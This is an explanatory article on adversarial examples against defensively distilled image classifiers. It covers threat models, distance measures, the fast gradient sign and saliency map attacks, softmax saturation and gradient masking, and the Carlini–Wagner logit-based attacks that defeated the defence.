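# Black-box adversarial attacks on defensively distilled neural networks

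## Adversarial examples, what the attacker can see, and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In image recognition, the change is often too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences against it ever since. One of the best known is defensive distillation, from 2015, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first and is intended to make the second harder to fool. It blocked nearly every attack of its day, but later failed both against attackers who could read the network's internals and against "black-box" attackers, who had no such access.

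The experiments on defensive distillation differ in the attacker's goal, how much the image could change, and what the attacker could see. A result is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of pixel values, which researchers usually scale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so there x is a list of 784 numbers. The layers of the network turn x into one raw score per class, Z₁(x) to Zₘ(x) for m classes. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

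Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / (exp(Z₁(x)) + … + exp(Zₘ(x)))

The probabilities sum to 1, and the label C(x) is the class with the largest one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so an attacker who wants the second class to win has to lift its logit above the first. (Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before this step in training.)

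An adversarial example x′ is an image close to x that the classifier C mislabels. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) is any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t for a class t the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because they have to reach a particular region that may be far away, whereas an untargeted attack can cross the nearest boundary of the correct class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

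They also measured how much the choice of target class matters. One version of their attack, guided by the output probabilities of an ordinary MNIST network, succeeded on 80% of images when they counted only the easiest wrong class for each image. The same attack on the same network succeeded on 44% with a random wrong class and 18% with the hardest.

### How far the image has moved

"Close" needs a number, and three measures are in common use. Take an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0, 1, 0.4), and change it to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The middle two pixels have moved by 0.6 and 0.8. (Real attacks make far smaller changes; these give round numbers.)

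| Measure | What it records | On the 0 to 1 scale | On the 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | Euclidean distance, √(0.6² + 0.8²) | 1.0 | 255 |
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.8 | 204 |

Changing all four pixels by 0.5 instead would leave L2 at 1.0, raise L0 to 4 and lower L∞ to 0.5. The same attack can therefore be small under one measure and large under another. Carlini and Wagner decline to call any of the three the right one, since none matches human perception exactly. With L∞, attackers usually fix a limit ε and search only the ε-neighbourhood of x, the set of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

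Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and some papers report distances on that scale. Converting from the 0 to 1 scale multiplies L2 and L∞ by 255 and squared L2 by 255², or 65,025, but leaves L0 unchanged. On the 0 to 1 scale, the smallest change a file can store is 1/255, about 0.004, and an ε of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. An attack that makes finer changes can fail once the image is rounded, so Carlini and Wagner round every image to whole grey levels before they count it as a success. When computing L0 for colour images, some authors count a changed pixel once, while others count each of its three colour channels.

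### Two early gradient attacks

The inventors of defensive distillation tested it against two attacks that use gradients. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the image is how fast that quantity changes as each pixel gets brighter. Computing it exactly requires the network's parameters.

The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label y. The attack takes one step that increases it:

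x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The targeted version replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus, so the step makes the target class more likely.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect using a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels. If each of n pixels moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 7.84, although no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects on the sum cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

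Their results support this. At ε = 0.25, the method made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the method altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% of them at ε = 0.1. The two values of ε are not on the same scale, because preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixels a standard deviation of about 0.5.

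The method was designed to be fast. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, warn against using it as the only test. The method also depends entirely on the gradient having a usable sign, which a defence removes when it flattens or distorts gradients (gradient masking).

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took the opposite approach, with large changes to few pixels. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack is a targeted attack, named after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels the attack adds up two quantities:

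- α, the rate at which the target class's score rises as the two pixels get brighter;
- β, the rate at which the scores of all other classes, taken together, rise.

The attack considers only pixel pairs with α > 0 and β < 0. It picks the pair with the largest −α·β, sets both pixels to full brightness, recomputes the table and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target label or when it has changed the maximum number of pixels allowed.

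The attack works on pairs of pixels because very few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, a pixel with a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes fails the condition on β. A pixel with derivatives of −0.5 and −6 fails the condition on α. Together they meet both conditions, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9. The attack takes its derivatives from the logits because the softmax step produced extreme values that made the map less accurate.

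Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 MNIST images, targeting all nine wrong digits for each. It reached the target in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Because the attack turns the altered pixels fully white, the L∞ distance is often close to its maximum even when L0 is small. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel but keeps L∞ small.

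### What the attacker can see

Both attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the network. Someone attacking an online service usually has much less access, and the possible levels can be roughly ranked.

| What the attacker has | What this makes possible | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and all parameters | Exact gradients of the logits or probabilities | white-box, gradient-based |
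| Queries that return the class probabilities | Estimating gradients from how the probabilities shift between queries | score-based, oracle, black-box |
| Queries that return only the label | Tracing where the label flips | label-only, decision-based, hard-label, oracle, black-box |
| No queries, but data similar to the training data | Training a substitute model and attacking that instead | transfer, no-box, black-box |

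A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the model's answer. "Black-box" appears three times in the last column, with a different meaning each time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, call their attack black-box and give the attacker the full probability vector for any image. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), the attacker sees only the final label. They point out that "oracle", another popular term, does not specify what information an attack uses. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, count an attacker as black-box if they can either query the model or collect a similar dataset. They add that making the model assign an image to a chosen class is harder for any of these attackers than for one who has the model's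 parameters.

Two papers can both report that a black-box attack broke defensive distillation while describing quite different attackers. Any of these attackers may know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the parameters stay hidden, because a defence that depends on its method staying secret offers little security.

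Ranking attackers on a single scale of access is also a simplification. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts the attacks by four separate factors: whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the training data, and how much of that data the attacker has. An attacker may have a substitute model and also query the target. Many commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely classes, which reveals more than a single label but less than the full set of probabilities.

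### What a success rate must state

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong label the attacker wants. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calls such rates "meaningful only under a defined threat model", a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

A success rate is nearly meaningless without a distortion limit, because an attacker who can change the image without restriction can replace it with a picture of the target class and succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues use this fact to check experiments. Success should climb to 100% as the limit loosens, and if it does not, something is wrong with the attack. The choice of limit also needs a justification. In the saliency map experiment the limit was 14.5% of the pixels, which at two pixels per step allows 112 of 784. The researchers chose this limit because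 success barely improved beyond it, and then tested it on people recruited online. Participants named the digit correctly about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784) had changed, against 95.3% for untouched images. Above that threshold their accuracy was 71%, so a higher limit would have counted as successes more images that people also misread.

For attacks that query the model, the number of queries allowed also matters. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to all the probabilities succeeded nearly every time. Attacks with the same success rate can also need very different numbers of queries. In another of their comparisons, two attacks reached 100%, but one averaged 2,317 queries while the other averaged 117 because it first tried adversarial examples made on substitute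 models.

Some attacks do not need a success rate. The label-only method of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Because the image is misclassified from the start, Brendel and colleagues compare attacks by the median squared L2 distance that remains between it and the original.

The reported success rate also depends on which images are counted. Liu and colleagues divide by all their test images, including those the network misclassified before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner trained is 80% accurate, so an untargeted attack scored this way would start with a 20% success rate. A targeted attack would start at about 2% if the targets were chosen at random and the network's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

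The other is averaging distortion over successful attempts only. In the experiment where success fell from 80% for the easiest target class to 18% for the hardest, the average L2 distance also fell, from 4.55 to 2.93. This is probably because the attack failed on every image that needed a large change, so the lower average doesn't show that hard targets take smaller changes. A version guided by the logits succeeded on all images, and its average distance rose from 1.94 for the easiest target to 6.03 for the hardest.

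## How defensive distillation works and why its gradients vanish

Defensive distillation adapts a technique for making networks smaller. In the original technique, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a large network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network trains on those labels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) kept this procedure but gave both networks the same architecture, because the aim was to resist adversarial examples rather than to save computation.

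### The training procedure

With a temperature T, the softmax becomes:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / (exp(Z₁(x)/T) + … + exp(Zₘ(x)/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/m. Changing T never changes the order of the classes, because the softmax divides every logit by the same positive number.

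The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the training images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and replace the image's label with the teacher's full list of probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images and the new labels, again at T. This is the distilled model.
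4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the distilled model.

The labels in step 1 are "hard", with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The labels from step 2 are "soft". Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 that the teacher labels as 7 with probability 0.6 and as 1 with probability 0.4. This soft label includes the image's resemblance to a 1, which a hard label would leave out.

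Both networks train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, where y₁ to yₘ are the entries of the label:

loss = −(y₁ log F₁(x) + … + yₘ log Fₘ(x))

With a hard label, only the correct class contributes to the loss, and training pushes its probability towards 1 even if the image is ambiguous. With a soft label, every class contributes, and the loss is smallest when the distilled network's probabilities equal the teacher's. A perfectly trained distilled network would therefore be a copy of the teacher. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the distilled network's greater resistance to imperfect training and a limited number of images.

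### The 2015 and 2016 results

Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network for MNIST and a larger one for CIFAR-10. Without distillation, these classified 99.51% and 80.95% of the test images correctly. The team attacked them with its own saliency map method, which pushes a few input values to an extreme. They drew 100 random images from each test set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. The attack could again change at most 112 input values. That is 14.3% of an MNIST image but only 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

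| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the effect came with higher temperatures. The small rises and falls in the attack success rate on MNIST above T = 20 mean little, since 0.45% of 900 attempts is four successes and 1.45% is thirteen.

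The defence had little effect on accuracy. The MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature, and the CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose slightly, to 81.39%.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated the average share of an image that the attack had to change to reach the easiest wrong class. On MNIST, this rose from 1.55% of the pixels without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% of the input values to 2.56% at T = 50. The MNIST figure is suspiciously close to 14.3%, the limit at which the attack stops. If failed attempts were included in the average at that limit, the average mostly reflects the limit, and the nearest adversarial example could be much closer to the original image.

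For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they also computed the average size of the derivatives that the attack follows. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They described this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and took it as a sign that the network had become much less sensitive to its input.

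One detail of the set-up matters here. The original saliency map attack took its derivatives from the logits. Against distilled models the team took them from the softmax probabilities instead, as the inventors told Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. (The logit version fails on distilled models too, but for a different reason: it gives changes in hopeless classes as much weight as changes in the leading ones, and larger logits make this worse.)

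The 2015 paper left other attacks to future work and named the fast gradient sign method as one that might still succeed. Papernot and McDaniel tested this method on MNIST in a short July 2016 report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. With ε = 0.3, it fooled the undefended network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images. Its success rate fell as the temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100.

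### A smoother function or larger logits

Papernot and colleagues explained these results by smoothness: the distilled model's output changes more slowly around each image, so an attacker has to change the image more. Their argument starts from the derivative of a class probability with respect to pixel j. At temperature T it is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₖ Fₖ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₖ/∂xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes k. If the logits stay fixed, a higher T makes this derivative smaller, both through the factor 1/T and because the logits are divided by T inside the softmax. A network in training at high temperature would therefore react less to small changes in its input.

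But the deployed model runs at T = 1, where the factor 1/T is gone. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that changing the temperature leaves the weights the same, so the model should keep its lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis. They also drew on learning theory, in which a training method generalises well if it fits its data and its result barely changes when one training example is swapped for another. They argued that soft labels provide this stability, but stated that they had not strictly proved that a distilled model generalises better than an ordinary one.

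The weak point is the assumption that the logits stay fixed. In their short paper, also from July 2016, Carlini and Wagner pointed out that training makes the logits grow by a factor of about T. Training lowers the teacher's loss by moving the correct class's probability towards 1. Since the softmax divides every logit by T, the teacher needs logits T times as large to reach the same probabilities as an ordinary network. The distilled model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature, so its logits grow too.

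They checked this by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30 in a network that distinguished two digits. In both cases, the logits grew by less than a factor of T.

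During training, the larger logits and the division by T roughly cancel. At deployment, the logits remain large but are no longer divided by T, so the softmax saturates, giving almost all the probability to one class. The predicted labels are the same at T = 1 as at T = 100 because dividing the logits by T preserves their order.

The 2015 paper contained a sign of saturation. Papernot and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in the correct class, counting each misclassified image as zero. It rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The network's accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so its average confidence on the images it classified correctly must have been about 99.6%. The team regarded the higher confidence as a benefit of the defence.

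An experiment by Katzir and Elovici helps separate the two explanations. They skipped the teacher, trained a single network on ordinary hard labels at high temperature, and then set the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack were about equal to those of full defensive distillation. If the soft labels had made the model robust, a network trained without them should have done worse.

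Saturation does not fully explain why the fast gradient sign method fails on distilled models. Carlini and Wagner later divided a distilled model's logits by T before the softmax, which should restore the gradients, but the method still failed, and they could not explain why.

*E-SMAD* (2026), a defence that combines several distilled networks, still uses the smoothness explanation, attributing smoother boundaries between classes to high-temperature distillation. One test used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient sign steps within the ε-neighbourhood. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% at temperatures from 2 to 11 and fell as low as 1.90% at temperatures from 20 to 29. Saturation could produce the same pattern, so the drop alone is not evidence of smoother boundaries.

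### Deriving the vanishing gradient

Suppose class 1 is the correct one and the temperature is 1. The cross-entropy loss is then

loss = −log F₁ = −Z₁ + log(exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

The derivative of the last term with respect to Zᵢ is exp(Zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is Fᵢ. The term −Z₁ contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. In terms of the label entries yᵢ, this gives

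∂loss/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ − yᵢ

To get the gradient with respect to the image, multiply each of these by the gradient of its logit and add them up:

∇ₓ loss = (F₁ − y₁)·∇ₓZ₁ + … + (Fₘ − yₘ)·∇ₓZₘ

When the output equals the label, every bracket is zero and so is the gradient, whatever the logits are doing. The probabilities add up to 1, so F₁ − 1 equals −(F₂ + … + Fₘ), and the same gradient can take another form:

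∇ₓ loss = F₂·∇ₓ(Z₂ − Z₁) + … + Fₘ·∇ₓ(Zₘ − Z₁)

Each term is the gradient of Zᵢ − Z₁ multiplied by the probability Fᵢ. The gradient points in the direction that most quickly increases the logit of wrong class i relative to that of the correct class, which is what an attacker wants to know. Distillation preserves these directions, and its larger logits even make the gradients longer, but the probabilities multiplying them are almost zero.

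The next table gives hypothetical numbers for a two-class network in which the correct class leads by a logit gap of 10. We assume that distillation multiplies this gap by exactly T. The losing class has probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is very nearly exp(−gap) when the gap is large.

| Network | Logit gap at deployment | Probability of the losing class | Value in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
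| Ordinary | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Distilled at T = 5 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0 |

Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, because it runs faster on graphics processors. The smallest positive number it can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero. This happens once the gap exceeds about 104, which in this example means at any temperature above 10.4. Double precision uses 64 bits and goes down to about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the value would still round to zero at T = 100, but not at T = 20.

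Rounding distorts the gradient even before the losing class's probability underflows to zero. Single precision keeps only about seven significant digits, so once the gap exceeds about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. Its bracket, F₁ − 1, then becomes zero while the losing class's bracket is still positive, so the computed gradient is missing the term that lowers the correct logit. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify both underflow and rounding as reasons why attacks on the cross-entropy loss make networks look more robust than they are. The error depends on the gap between the two largest logits, and they correct for it by rescaling the logits according to that gap. Undistilled networks can have the same problem when their logits are large.

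At T = 100, gradients can vanish even when the network is not confident during training. A gap of 1.04, which corresponds to probabilities of 74% and 26%, becomes a gap of 104 at test time, and the smaller probability rounds to zero. This is consistent with the finding that derivatives fell below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It may also explain why attack success levelled off at high temperatures. Papernot and colleagues thought that the teacher's probabilities were already almost uniform by T = 40, so raising the temperature could not soften them much further. If saturation is the cause, the gradients of most images have already vanished by that temperature, so raising it further has little effect.

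A zero gradient affects the two attacks from the original tests differently. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of 10⁻²² works as well as a gradient of 1. But when the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack returns the original image. Its success rate of under 1.5% at T = 100 is close to what unmodified images would give, if images that the model already misclassifies count as successes. Carlini and Wagner measured an error rate of 0.9% for their own MNIST network distilled at that temperature.

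The saliency map attack uses the derivatives of the output probabilities. The derivative of a probability Fᵢ with respect to its own logit Zᵢ is Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ), and with respect to another logit Zₖ it is −Fᵢ·Fₖ. If one probability is 1 and the others are 0, all of these products are zero. The attack then finds no pair of pixels worth changing and stops.

The cross-entropy loss for a targeted attack, by contrast, has a large gradient. The label entry is 1 for the target class, whose probability is almost 0, so its bracket is about −1, while the bracket for the correct class is about +1. Katzir and Elovici therefore argue that defensive distillation can stop untargeted attacks but not targeted ones. In their two-digit experiment at T = 30, the ordinary fast gradient sign method failed and its targeted version succeeded.

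Their result seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's report that L-BFGS makes no progress on a distilled model because the gradient is zero. L-BFGS is an early targeted attack that also minimises a cross-entropy loss. The difference may come from how the software computes the gradient. The derivative of −log F for the target class contains 1/F, and the derivative of the softmax contains F, so the two factors cancel algebraically. But they can't cancel if a program computes F first and rounds it to zero.

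### Gradient masking and real robustness

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this kind of failure gradient masking, which covers defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more exact definition, in which a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Its example is a saturated softmax whose numerical errors lead to zero gradients. Under both definitions, the adversarial examples still exist, and the attacker has lost only one way of finding them.

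Real robustness concerns the adversarial examples themselves. Papernot and colleagues defined the robustness of a classifier as the average, over natural images, of the smallest change that alters the label:

robustness = average over x of min { ‖δ‖ : C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) }

This definition depends only on labels. If an attack succeeds, the smallest change is no larger than the one it found. A failed attack is evidence about the smallest change only if there is reason to think the attack would have found a change that worked.

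Multiplying all the logits of a trained, undefended network by 100 changes no labels, so every adversarial example still works and the network is no more robust. But the scaling saturates the softmax, and attacks that follow the gradient of its output begin to fail. Defensive distillation also saturates the softmax, but it trains a new network whose boundaries between classes may have moved, so it could add some real robustness. Researchers could not use the attacks of 2015 to measure how much, because saturation alone would have stopped them.

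Later researchers refined the term "gradient masking". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily spoils the gradients, as distinct from those whose training happens to do so, and lists numerical instability among the causes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. This suits defensive distillation, where the share of images with vanishing gradients grows with the temperature.

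In 2015, Papernot and colleagues did not expect attackers to find a way around the defence. They wrote that existing attacks were already designed to be close to optimal against any model, and that even if an attacker knew about the distillation, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". But if the gradients vanish because the softmax saturates, there are fairly obvious ways to adapt. An attacker can use the gradients of the logits, rescale the logits before the softmax, or take gradients from another network. Carlini and Wagner published an attack of this kind within a year, and examples made on substitute models also fooled distilled ones.

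Two of the inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, later accepted the diagnosis. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the defence destroys the gradients these attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error", and referred to the original method's numerical instabilities. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image several times with some neurons randomly switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The image's new label gives some of the probability to an extra "outlier" class, and gives it more when the uncertainty is higher.

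On MNIST the new version reached 97.28% accuracy, against 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. As long as the L2 distance stayed below 4, it either correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the images altered by the fast gradient and saliency map attacks. A stronger optimisation attack could still get past it at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST.

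### Label smoothing, a cheaper relative

Defensive distillation requires training two networks, whereas label smoothing produces soft labels without a teacher, by moving a fixed amount of probability from the correct class to the others. In the version that Papernot and colleagues tried, with ten classes, the correct class gets 0.9 and each wrong class gets 0.01, so a 7 that looks like a 1 receives the same label as a 7 that looks like a 9.

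Label smoothing did little to stop the saliency map attack, which still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST, compared with under 1% against the distilled model. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gap to the information about similar classes that only the teacher's probabilities contain. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow had found that label smoothing partly resisted the fast gradient sign method. Papernot's team suggested that it might be enough against simple attacks that need little computation, but not against iterative ones.

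Differences in the logits may also explain the gap. Label smoothing penalises a network for being too confident. With labels of 0.9 and 0.01, the loss is smallest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(90), or about 4.5. That margin is far too small to saturate the softmax, whereas distillation at T = 100 can produce margins in the hundreds. Katzir and Elovici's single-network experiment also supports this explanation, because it matched full distillation without using information about similar classes.

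Label smoothing can mask gradients. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that networks trained with it resist most gradient-based attacks and can score higher than most commonly accepted defences, but their robustness is unstable and other attacks succeed. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately masked gradients by combining label smoothing with training on examples from the fast gradient sign method, starting each example from a larger random change than usual. The resulting network appeared highly robust because the attacks had trouble optimising against it.

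## White-box attacks on the logits

A saturated softmax gives little protection against an attacker who has the network's parameters. The logits still respond to small changes in the image, and the attacker can compute their gradients exactly. White-box attacks using these gradients found adversarial examples for nearly every image on distilled networks. The distances between the original and adversarial images are a benchmark for attacks that use only probabilities or labels.

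### Repairing the saliency map attack

In their short paper of July 2016, Carlini and Wagner started from the saliency map attack, which had succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts on MNIST at T = 100, and made three changes to it. The main one divides the logits by T before the softmax:

F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T)

Dividing the logits by the temperature T leaves the labels unchanged, but the probabilities are no longer saturated and their derivatives no longer vanish. With two classes and a logit gap of 200, for example, dividing by 100 raises the losing class's probability from almost zero to 0.12. The attacker probably doesn't need to know T exactly, since any divisor that reduces the gaps to a few units should have a similar effect.

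The other two changes concern how the attack picks pixels. The original looks for the pair with the largest −α·β, where α is the effect on the target class and β the effect on all the others. Carlini and Wagner used α − β instead, which they found slightly more successful, and searched single pixels rather than pairs. Their rule picks the pixel p with the largest value of

2·∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − (∂F̂₁/∂xₚ + … + ∂F̂ₘ/∂xₚ)

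The bracket is always zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and their derivatives therefore cancel. So the rule simply picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. This also explains why the attack no longer needs pairs. Any pixel that raises the target's probability lowers the other probabilities by the same total amount, so single pixels now meet both of the attack's conditions. An MNIST image has about 390 times as many pairs as pixels, so the search becomes much cheaper. (The old product would rank the pixels in the same order, since −α·β is now α². It is not clear where the slight gain from the new formula came from.)

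On a network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, which Carlini and Wagner give as 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures they tested between 1 and 100. The same attack did worse on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack for distilled networks. The unmodified attack had succeeded more than 86% of the time on ordinary MNIST networks.

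### The Carlini–Wagner optimisation attacks

The saliency map attack is greedy. It picks whatever pixel looks best at each step and never takes a change back, so a smaller set of pixels might have been enough. In their longer paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change directly. For a target class t, the problem is to

minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

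Gradient methods cannot handle the condition on the label, which flips abruptly from one class to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss f that is zero or negative exactly when the label is t, and minimised a weighted sum. For the L2 measure, this sum is

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the image towards the target, and the constant c sets the balance. They tried seven choices of f and settled on the difference between two logits:

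f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Suppose a distilled network gives three classes logits of 300, 120 and 40, and the attacker wants the third. The loss is the leading logit minus the target logit, 300 − 40 = 260. Its gradient is the gradient of the leading logit minus the gradient of the target logit, and it is not scaled down when the gap is large. If the second class takes the lead during the attack, the loss uses its logit instead of the first class's.

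The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the loss stops falling. At κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used when attacking a network directly, the loss has no further effect once the two logits are equal, leaving the optimiser to shrink the change to the input. A larger κ produces examples that the network misclassifies by a wide margin, which makes them more likely to fool other networks too. Because a distilled network has far larger logits, the same κ is a much weaker requirement there.

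Saturation does not affect this attack because the loss does not use the softmax. The size of the logits does not matter much either. If distillation multiplied every logit by 100, the loss at κ = 0 would also be 100 times larger, and a constant c 100 times smaller would give the same sum.

Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, repeating the optimisation for each value. The distance term dominates if c is too small, so the image barely changes, while too large a c makes the optimiser prioritise reaching the target and change the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the resulting images were further from the originals. When they compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps for each with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its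 step sizes.

Logits guide attacks better than probabilities do, even on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start. A loss based on that probability needs a very large weight c to start changing the image, and once the probability begins to rise, the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. One such loss needed an average c of 10⁶ and reached a random target on only 55% of MNIST images, while the logit difference reached it on all of them. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its average distance was about a quarter larger.

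There remains the condition that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels that leave the range can disrupt the optimiser or leave it stuck on a flat spot. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

xᵢ′ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any real number wᵢ gives a valid pixel, so the optimiser can search over w without constraints.

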